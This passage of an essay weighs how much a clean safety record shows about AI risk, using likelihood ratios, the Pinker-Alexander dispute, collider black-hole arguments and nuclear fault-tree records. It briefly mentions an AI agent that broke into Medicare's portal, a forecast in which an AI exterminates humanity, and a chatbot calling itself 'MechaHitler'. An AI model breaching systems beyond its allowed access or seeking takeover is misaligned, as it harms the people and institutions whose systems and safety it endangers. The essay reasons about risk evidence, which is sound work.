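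Another comment on the same post suggests that a harmless step is more informative when disasters have early symptoms. An old man who has just passed a thorough medical examination is less likely to die this month than the average man his age, because many fatal illnesses, such as cancer, cause symptoms months before death. If AI catastrophes also have early symptoms, a release that shows none is better evidence of safety than one more harmless dose.

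### Releases as tests

Iterative deployment, which OpenAI has championed, relies on such symptoms. The developer releases a somewhat more capable model, watches what goes wrong, fixes it and uses what it has learned to decide on the next release. Defenders of this policy need only assume that each model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over, rather than stationarity over many years. They can also argue that holding models back until they are much more powerful would make the first public test far more dangerous.

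Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a broader version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They give examples of failures that testing missed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected any to last that long. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help in spotting the disease early.

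Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, as they did electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until their owners had redesigned them around it. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are serious, and a system has to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone trusts it with more critical work. If a robot ignored traffic laws because it had been told to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down long before it could do anything worse. Their argument is about adoption, so they can accept that the models are improving very quickly.

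*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project (the group behind the AI 2027 forecast), argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to adopt approved prediction tools, but doctors started asking ChatGPT, and one study found that 76 per cent used it in clinical decisions. After an update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", the social network X briefly took it offline and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

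The Grok episode is some evidence against the idea that bad behaviour in minor roles keeps a system out of important ones, but it doesn't refute it, because answering questions on a social network is much less critical than running a power station. A more serious problem for the idea is that AI companies use their own models before anyone else adopts them. The agent that entered Medicare's portal was working inside OpenAI, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks could not have prevented the breach.

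AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous but argues that continuous growth can still be very steep. In early March 2020, some observers of COVID-19 extrapolated its growth, while others relied on a long and accurate record of the world usually changing slowly, which was about to stop applying.

Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed their claim in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to slowly adopt the technology, and that they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They rely instead on strengthening society's defences. Programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Attackers had the upper hand for a time, but the programs made software safer because defenders could use them too. This is a plausible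 reason to expect the harm to stay limited, but it depends on work that schools, hospitals and power companies have yet to do.

### When small steps are informative

Small steps provide a warning only if a release falls between the level at which minor harms appear and the level at which a catastrophe becomes possible. Suppose minor harms begin at a time horizon of eight hours and a catastrophe becomes possible at 32 hours. If each release doubles the horizon, at least one must fall in this fourfold gap, but a release that multiplies the horizon by seven can skip it.

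A jump of that size is plausible. Before METR had published a measurement of Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated its horizon at 87 hours, about seven times that of Opus 4.6. METR's figure of at least 16 hours is consistent with that estimate but doesn't confirm it. Marcus cites a broader index of capabilities on which the model was close to the earlier trend, so the jump may have been limited to certain skills. But a jump in one skill could be enough if a catastrophe requires that skill.

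The harm must also come in small sizes. A company will see many small wrongful refunds before it sees a ruinous one, but there may be no small pathogen attacks before a large one. As the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical know-how as well as information. If a model removes one of these obstacles, the others may still stop every attack, and the record looks the same as if the model had given no help. The count could stay at zero until the last obstacle is removed. To get an earlier warning, someone would have to look for failed attempts, such as suspicious orders for synthetic DNA.

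Finally, people need time to act on the warning. If horizons double every four and a half months, models would take about nine months to go from an eight-hour horizon to a 32-hour one. The Medicare breach took three months to become public, and a similar delay would leave six months to understand the problem and fix it. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would leave about six weeks. In that case, prompt disclosure would give people three times as long to respond, without slowing releases.

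## Weighing the record against rival hypotheses

According to premise 5, a clean record is almost as probable if language models are dangerous as if they are safe. If the two probabilities differ at all, the record is still evidence, and we can calculate how strong it is.

### What four clean years are worth

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. Bayes' theorem gives the updated odds as the starting odds multiplied by this ratio.

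Suppose that dangerous models have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and safe ones a 0.01 per cent chance. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is then 81.5 per cent (0.95^4) if the models are dangerous and 99.96 per cent if they are safe, a likelihood ratio of about 1.23 to 1 in favour of safety. Someone who began at even odds should now put the probability of danger at about 45 per cent, and someone who began by putting it at 90 per cent should lower it to about 88 per cent.

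The result depends on how dangerous the dangerous hypothesis is. The last column of the table starts from even odds each time.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe if dangerous | Likelihood ratio for safety after four clean years | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 20% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 5% | 1.23 to 1 | 45% |
| 1% | 1.04 to 1 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1.004 to 1 | 49.9% |

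The record is good evidence against the view, held in 2022, that chatbots had an even chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It barely affects the case for a risk of 1 per cent a year, which would still be alarming if the catastrophe could kill millions. When two yearly rates are both small, a record with no catastrophes is more likely under the lower rate by a factor of roughly e^(d × t), where d is the difference between the rates and t is the number of years. For rates of 5 per cent and 0.01 per cent, it takes 45 years without a catastrophe for this factor to reach ten.

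Incidents also belong in the calculation. Suppose a break-in like the one at Medicare is three times as probable if models are dangerous as if they are safe. That single incident would outweigh the four clean years, and an observer who began at even odds would end at a 71 per cent probability that models are dangerous. The factor of three is invented. People who disagree about whether the incidents of 2026 were warnings or test failures are in effect disagreeing about its size.

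### A danger that has not started yet

A third hypothesis is that models are safe up to some level of capability, which none has reached, and dangerous beyond it. A clean record so far is as probable under this hypothesis as it is if models are simply safe. If an observer starts by giving each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third, four clean years lower "dangerous now" to 29 per cent and raise both "safe" and "dangerous later" to 35.5 per cent. The probability of danger now or later falls only from 66.7 to 64.5 per cent.

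If a clean record cannot count against the hypothesis that catastrophe begins at some threshold, all the support for that hypothesis must come from other evidence. The record can test it once its supporters say where the threshold might be. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that no threshold exists, and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over the next ten generations of models, with a catastrophe certain as soon as one crosses it. After four harmless generations, the probability that a threshold lies ahead has fallen from 50 to 37.5 per cent. The probability that the next generation will cross it has risen from 5 to 6.25 per cent, because four of the ten possible locations have been ruled out. The observer can therefore have good reason to worry less about AI as a whole but more about the next release.

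### When a clean record is strong evidence

Humanity has a far longer record of surviving natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, began with only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction had been one in 14,000 a year, the probability of lasting that long would have been below one in a million, so they consider higher rates almost certainly ruled out. At a rate of one in 87,000, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving that long, and they think the true rate is probably lower. Using the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers this second bound to one in 870,000.

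If the annual risk of extinction were one in 10,000, humanity would have had about a one in 490 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, compared with 82 per cent if the risk were one in a million. Humanity's survival is therefore evidence for the lower rate over the higher one, by a factor of about 400 million.

The bound works because the record is many times longer than the average wait for an extinction at the rates it excludes, the hazards stayed roughly the same throughout, and nobody can have overlooked an extinction. Some would object that only survivors can do this calculation, which is the anthropic shadow again, but Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors found that survivorship bias was unlikely to affect their bounds. They could also compare the bounds with independent evidence, such as how long other mammal species and early humans lasted and how often the known hazards occur.

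Humanity's long survival doesn't rule out a high risk from dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war, biological warfare and AI. For older dangers, it firmly rules out a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000. Ruling out even a 5 per cent yearly risk from AI as firmly would take about 390 years without harm, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

### Whether the argument proves too much

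If four years without observed harm are such weak evidence of safety, it may seem impossible to show that any technology is safe, or even to rule out a catastrophe caused by coffee.

The same calculation gives much stronger evidence of safety for coffee. Suppose coffee had a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a large share of the people who drink it. Europeans have drunk it for about 400 years, and the probability of going that long without such an event would be 1.8 per cent. The record therefore favours safety by 56 to 1, compared with 1.04 to 1 for four years of language models.

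Coffee's past safety can't refute the claim that coffee will become lethal in 2050, because we would expect the same record so far whether or not the claim were true. We reject the claim because nothing we know about coffee gives us a reason to believe it. A harmless record so far also can't refute the claim that language models will become dangerous later, but their growing capability gives that claim some support. The critic's argument therefore doesn't count against every technology.

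On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander rejects the argument that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. He compares it to arguing that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut was one. A better version of the argument could use coffee as a reminder that most alarms are false, but he thinks nobody has shown that false alarms outnumber the dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

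He adds that an example chosen because it supports a conclusion provides almost no evidence for it, while one drawn at random would provide a little. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This example shows that experts can be wrong about what is possible, which hardly anyone denies.

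### Uncertainty and experience

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody had foreseen the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction caused by AI was one distant possibility among many, and that we should "take the plunge". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses him of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. Alexander writes that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they didn't know what was going to happen.

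Cowen called this a gross misrepresentation in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He said that Alexander had ignored historical reasoning, competition with China, the fact that AI was coming anyway and the possibility that nobody can make it safer until we have seen more of it. Most of these are reasons to go ahead despite the risk and don't show that it is low. Cowen also appealed to Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty too deep to express in probabilities. If that applies here, we can't call extinction a "distant possibility" any more than we can give it Alexander's figure at the time, 33 per cent.

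A defender could appeal to base rates instead. Alexander imagines someone pointing out that humanity has made 100 major inventions since the start of agriculture and that none has killed everyone. He replies that a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one about a dozen times in human evolution, and that the older one died out each time. The exact form of the rule of three gives a chance of extinction below 3 per cent per invention for the first comparison and above 78 per cent per successor for the second. (The second comparison is doubtful, because a species can also disappear by gradually turning into its successor.) The data don't show which group AI belongs to, so we need an argument about whether AI is more like the inventions or the successor species.

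Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance has a similar weakness. He says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Yet he rightly rejects listing 100 possible futures and giving each 1 per cent, because the answer depends on how one divides up the futures. Dividing them into "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not" is just as arbitrary. He doesn't rely on the 50 per cent rule for his estimate of 33 per cent, which he says comes from long thought about the question.

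David Hume offers a better defence of relying on the record. He held that we learn only from experience which causes produce which effects, and in his essay "Of Commerce" he warned against long chains of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. We have no experience of machines much more intelligent than we are. A Humean would therefore put little trust in predictions of doom derived from first principles and want AI safety researchers to study how real systems behave. Pinker makes a similar complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he describes the case for existential risk from AI as abstract reasoning that adds one dubious assumption after another.

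A chain of ten assumptions, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, has only an 11 per cent chance of holding throughout. That is a good reason not to be nearly certain of doom. But 11 per cent would still be an enormous risk, and other routes to the same disaster may not need all ten assumptions. Hume's principle also limits how much the record can reassure us, because a much more capable model may not behave like its predecessors. Empiricism should make people less sure of any extreme estimate, including one close to zero.

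### Failed predictions of doom

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists failed prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller thinks AI's critics are more cunning because they speak of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, so if everyone is still alive in ten years, they can claim to have been 90 per cent right.

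According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and Hinton called that "not unreasonable". Mueller is right that such a forecast is hard to refute. A decade without extinction would favour a forecast of zero over one of 10 per cent by only 1.11 to 1. But we could refute a series of such forecasts. If someone correctly gave each of 30 unrelated disasters a 10 per cent chance, the probability that none of them would happen would be only 4 per cent.

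Mueller's examples discredit warnings of catastrophe less than they seem to. The next war did not end European civilisation, but it killed tens of millions of people. Morgenthau was wrong that nuclear war was inevitable, but he may have been right that the danger was serious. Even with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the world would have had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding one for the 40 years from the first Soviet bomb in 1949 to the fall of the Berlin Wall.

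A prediction can also fail because people acted on it, as with the millennium bug. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that overcrowding would crush humanity on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster was partly joking, and had picked his birthday. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports on a Vienna conference marking the day, where participants gave serious examples of useful warnings. Alarm about acid rain and the ozone layer, backed by growing evidence of damage, led governments to cut pollution.

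Others have extended Mueller's complaint to technology in general. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cited the myth of Prometheus to argue that our culture has always feared its own inventions, even fire. In a public debate that year, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said people had raised similar alarms about every technological change. His examples were Socrates' opposition to writing, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and the fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

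In all these examples, the technology turned out to be acceptable. Anyone who warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport was right, so airships never appear on such lists. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from a group that has already passed a selection. The claim that people always raise the alarm is also doubtful. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which is sceptical of doomsday predictions, finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. Even when trains and electric lights changed city life after the 1860s, the closest thing was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. The article also accepts that we should judge each prediction's reasoning separately from the trend.

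A fair count would include harmful technologies and those that nobody warned about. Suppose 20 of every 100 technologies are harmful, and people raise the alarm about 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 40 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People raised the alarm | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| Nobody did | 4 | 48 | 8% |

Two thirds of the alarms are false, but an alarm still raises the probability of harm from 20 to 33 per cent. If people raised the alarm equally often about harmful and harmless technologies, an alarm would leave the probability at 20 per cent. A poor record can therefore make the critics' warnings worthless, but it can't bring the risk below what it would have been without them, unless critics are more likely to warn about a harmless technology than a harmful one. The technology's own record is different, because each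 year without harm directly lowers the probability of danger, if only slightly.

The two records overlap when a failed prediction follows from the theory that implies the danger. If a theory implied that models as capable as GPT-4 would seize control of computer networks, their failure to do so would count against the theory, not just the people who hold it. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes the writer Casey Mock, who claims that the doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception", but his main example is that they failed to foresee how the American government would react to their claims. That is a good reason to doubt their political judgement, but it has little bearing on how a more capable model would behave.

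### Pinker and Alexander

These questions came up together in a public dispute in 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker, whose claim about the decline of war Taleb had disputed, to debate the dangers of AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling competitive debates a spectator sport and suggesting that if they were to bet, they should bet on verifiable predictions. He stood by his view that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous, including the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

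Alexander responded by citing Pinker's own forecasts. By Alexander's account, Pinker has doubted since 2019, when GPT-2 was new, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 Alexander expected larger models to solve simple problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two. Pinker disagreed, but GPT-4 solved them. In 2023 Pinker noted another elementary mistake and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander concludes that progress will presumably level off at some point, but that nobody has given a good reason to expect this before AI reaches human level.

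Pinker has conceded part of this. In his letter, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to the Chinese news report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (IT之家). He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and thinks careful safety engineering will do more about them than talk of doomsday.

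Pinker's failed forecasts are limited as evidence in the same way as those of the doomers. They are a good reason to discount his views on how capable future models will be, and they weaken the hope that no model will ever reach a dangerous threshold. But they don't show that a model beyond that threshold would try to harm anyone. Pinker objects that the doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and GPT-4's ability to add up trophies does not affect that objection.

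In November, Pinker (2026) turned to the other side's forecasts. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* discusses AI 2027, the scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, which its authors considered the most likely year when they published, was only about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median estimates were somewhat later. But the passage he quotes puts the extermination in mid-2030, so the end of 2027 will test the forecast of how quickly AI improves but not the forecast of extinction.

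Pinker also questions the numbers, noting that Alexander has put the probability of extinction at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". The likelihood ratio can help check this charge. Alexander's estimate fell from 33 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in June 2026. A fall of that size requires a ratio of about 2 to 1, meaning evidence about twice as probable if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. Three clean years would supply only about 1.17 to 1, even if the danger were 5 per cent a year, so most of the change must have come from other evidence or from a change of mood. Alexander could answer Pinker by saying which observations moved him and by how much.

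Bets on extinction would not settle the disagreement, because nobody could collect if Alexander won. Humanity's survival would favour a risk estimate of 1 per cent over one of 25 per cent by only 1.32 to 1. Pinker's suggestion of verifiable predictions is more promising, provided the two sides expect different things to happen soon. They could bet, for example, on whether, within a year, a released agent with its safeguards on will break into an outside company's systems while doing ordinary work for a customer.

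## When knowledge of how a system works can replace a track record

Taleb makes an exception to the masquerade problem for cases where "we understand the process very well". Premise 6, that language models do not qualify, depends on what the exception requires.

To replace a track record, knowledge of how a system works must establish a limit on how large a loss can be or how often it can occur, which a clean record does not do. The limit must follow from tested premises and hold in conditions that nobody has observed. For example, the wire in a household fuse melts when too much current flows. Manufacturers have tested samples of the wire, and the limit on current applies even to an appliance that nobody has plugged in before. Mechanistic knowledge lets people derive such limits without waiting for failures.

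Knowing how part of a system works can be enough to replace a track record. Taleb distinguishes a variable, such as a share price, from its effect on a particular person. The price may be unpredictable, but an investor who buys an option on the share can lose no more than they paid for it. Similarly, an electrician can fit a fuse without knowing what will go wrong in the appliance. But the limit covers only one route to harm, so a fuse that prevents a fire in the wiring may not prevent an electric shock.

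A limit on probability also has to cover repeated use. Taleb's example is riding a motorcycle. If each ride carried a one in 10,000 chance of death, a person who set out to ride 10,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of dying on one of those rides.

### The collider argument

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva began smashing protons together, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and consume it. The collider had no track record yet, but cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had been hitting the Earth for 4.5 billion years, many of them with more energy than the collider can produce. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of its whole experimental programme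 about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun.

By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless programmes put the chance of disaster in the next one below three in 100,000. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that limit still allowed up to about 200,000 expected deaths. The Sun's record lowers that maximum to about 20.

These bounds assume that cosmic-ray collisions are equivalent to the collider's, which is not quite true. A cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and may pass through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole could emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

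Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed this difference in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* with a series of arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail.

Under the standard theory of gravity, the collider cannot make black holes. It could make them only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances. Even then, a black hole that small should disappear in about 10^-27 seconds. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes evaporate. Nobody had observed this, but there is also a separate reason to expect it, because anything that ordinary particles can form in a collision should be able to break up into ordinary particles again.

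Giddings and Mangano then suppose that the black hole survives. It would usually carry an electric charge, which would slow it down as it passed through matter. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would therefore have stopped inside the Earth or, if they were heavier, inside the Sun, and neither has been destroyed. This argument might not apply to a black hole without charge. But the process that would remove the charge is closely related to the one that makes black holes evaporate, and nobody has a consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate.

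They then assume that this happens anyway, and calculate how fast a neutral, stable black hole trapped in the Earth would grow. Where they are uncertain, they choose the assumption that gives the fastest growth. The growth time depends on the distance beyond which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the roughly five billion years the solar system has left.

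For larger distances, Giddings and Mangano use white dwarfs, dead stars with about the mass of the Sun in a volume like the Earth's, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Here they assume the slowest growth and the composition of cosmic rays that produces the fewest black holes. A suitable white dwarf would still trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, and they would destroy it within about 80 million years. Astronomers have found such stars that are about 100 million to 2.5 billion years old. The paper names eight, all with magnetic fields too weak to shield them from the cosmic rays.

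| Distance at which gravity becomes ordinary | A trapped black hole in the Earth | White dwarfs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 nanometres | Grows too slowly to matter | Give no firm limit |
| 1.5 to 20 nanometres | Grows too slowly to matter | Would not have survived |
| Above 20 nanometres | Could grow fast enough to matter | Would not have survived |

Every row has at least one protection and the middle row has two, so a moderate error in either boundary would not leave any row unprotected. Neutron stars, which are even denser, offer some further evidence for the top row.

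The argument works because it combines a mechanism with a very long natural record. Neither would have been enough alone, since the theory relied on a kind of radiation that nobody had detected and the record might have concerned the wrong kind of black hole. The calculations show which part of the record counts as exposure. They also avoid the anthropic shadow, because astronomers would have survived the destruction of a distant white dwarf. Reactors and language models have no natural counterpart that has been running for billions of years.

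*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the collider, points out that CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on evaporation, while the 2008 review relied on cosmic rays and was presented as a continuation. When a conclusion stays the same but its justification changes, readers have reason to suspect that the conclusion came first. That suspicion seems weak here because the new argument fills a known gap in the old one, and Ellis and colleagues still give evaporation as their first reason.

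### Fault trees and the reactor record

Nuclear reactor designers have to derive their limits from the design itself, mainly through probabilistic risk assessment (also called probabilistic safety assessment). An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree goes backwards from one system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers estimate a probability for each basic fault and combine them to get the frequency of an accident.

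Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together one time in 10,000, and the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and the plant loses all power once in about 9,000 years. Risk assessments allow for shared causes, but the result depends heavily on the size of the allowance. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

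Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared the predictions of safety assessments with history. Light-water reactors are the most common type, and for most of them assessments predict core damage once in 10,000 to 100,000 years of operation and a large release of radioactivity about a tenth as often. By then, the world's reactors had run for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 years.

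| | Expected at the highest predicted rate | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 to 4 |

The recorded numbers depend on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident or three. Even at the predicted rate, there would be an 8 to 19 per cent chance of three or more cases of core damage, so the first row is weak evidence against the predictions. The chance of two or more large releases would be only about 1 per cent or less, but one of the recorded releases was from Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the light-water predictions do not cover. Excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima as one accident raises the chance to 10 to 14 per cent. Sornette and colleagues also warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

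To include smaller accidents, the researchers used a list compiled by Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher. He had searched archives and news reports for nuclear accidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage, and found 99 between 1952 and 2009. Their losses fit a Pareto tail with an α of about 0.7, low enough to make the average loss mathematically infinite. An American study from the 1970s had predicted that accidents would quickly become rarer as losses rose above $1 billion, but accidents that cost more than this were about 100 times as frequent as it predicted.

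To explain the difference, Sornette and colleagues propose a simple model of cascades. After each stage of an accident, there is a probability β that it continues to another, and each new stage adds Λ times as much damage as the one before. Long cascades become rarer in proportion to β^n but more damaging in proportion to Λ^n. If Λ is above 1, the losses therefore have a fat tail with

α = |ln β| / ln Λ

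The predicted curve corresponds to a β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05, which gives an α of about 2.2. Sornette and colleagues call this risk "bounded" because its average and variance are finite, although it has no largest possible loss. The recorded losses correspond to a β of 0.95 and a Λ of 1.10, which gives an α of about 0.54, somewhat lower than the 0.7 they measured directly. The chance that the total damage reaches 1,000 times the initial damage is one in 4,400 in the first case and one in 11 in the second. A model can therefore be about 5 per cent wrong at each stage and hundreds of times wrong about the tail. Real reactors are much more complicated than this model, but any calculation that multiplies many uncertain steps may have the same weakness.

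Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, extended the data to 174 accidents. Among those costing at least $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, and accidents became less frequent. But the tail became fatter, with an α of about 0.55, and Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the damage since 1946. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) finds that the largest accidents may be too large even for a Pareto tail. The change around 1980 is less certain, because the 2012 study found no significant change in the tail between periods, and fuller reporting of small accidents could explain part of the lower median. Still, the decline in ordinary accidents clearly did not rule out an enormous one.

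### How nuclear engineers reply

According to Wheatley and colleagues, specialists in risk assessment reply that the method is sound but that most studies cover only part of the risk. Many cover only normal operation, or only faults that begin inside the plant. This is a fair defence of the method, since a study that leaves out tsunamis is not an estimate of their risk. But it also means that the final number is not a limit on the total risk, and only such a limit could replace a track record. Sornette and colleagues say that engineers have long used the assessments mainly to find weak points and to discuss safety with regulators. Fault trees can serve those purposes well even if the total is wrong.

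Other experts object to the statistics, saying that every reactor is unique and that the industry has learned from each accident, so the record describes plants that have since changed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators introduced full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. Fukushima led designers to work on cooling systems that can run for long periods without mains or generator power. This is the stationarity objection again, used to discount a bad record instead of a good one. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers' customers learn from accidents too, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses.

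The improvements probably explain much of the fall in the accident rate. But several of these accidents revealed a way for a disaster to happen that engineers had missed or underestimated, and fixing it doesn't show how many others remain. Sornette and colleagues do not consider the database reliable enough to base policy on. The reactor record therefore doesn't establish the true risk, but it gives good reason not to treat the assessments as an upper bound.

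A fault tree adds up the probabilities of the failure routes that somebody has thought of, so each omission makes the total too low. The argument for collider safety is less exposed to this problem because a star that has survived cosmic rays has survived everything they produced inside it, including anything physicists haven't thought of.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Any argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe, A the case in which the argument is sound, and ¬A the case in which it is not. An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The whole probability is

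P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report argues that a risk is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is one in 1,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall risk, while the possibility that the argument is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The total is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the report's figure.

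A lower calculated probability would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at a conference in Oxford. Replacing one in a billion with that figure would still leave the total at one in a million, but halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total.

Correcting for a possible mistake in a risk assessment matters much less when the original estimate is higher. Suppose an assessment puts core damage at one in 10,000 a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it missed something that makes the true rate three in 10,000. Allowing for that chance raises the estimate by only 2 per cent.

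A flaw could also mean that a report has overestimated the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning may be flawed too. Even with a 90 per cent chance that we should take the report at face value, the total would be about one in ten million, or 100 times the report's figure.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

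Nobody can measure the chance that a particular argument is flawed, but error rates in other fields suggest its rough size. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the leading journals. That range could be too low for a collider safety report because some flaws are never found, or too high because some retractions are for fraud and a typical paper gets less checking than such a report. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. Ord and colleagues infer that one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

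Another way to estimate the chance that a safety argument is wrong is to count its steps. An earlier argument, for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, concerned strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Its estimate that the risk was below two in a billion a year depended on about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error.

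Ord and colleagues also separate three places where an argument can fail:

| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. |
| Model | The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. |
| Theory | Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew about radioactive heating. |

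If an argument has a 99.9 per cent chance of using an adequate theory, a 99 per cent chance of using an adequate model and a 99.9 per cent chance of correct calculations, it still has about a 1.2 per cent chance of a flaw. The Castle Bravo designers made a serious error even though they were experts who knew the stakes, so a claim that the chance of a flaw is far lower than this needs a good justification.

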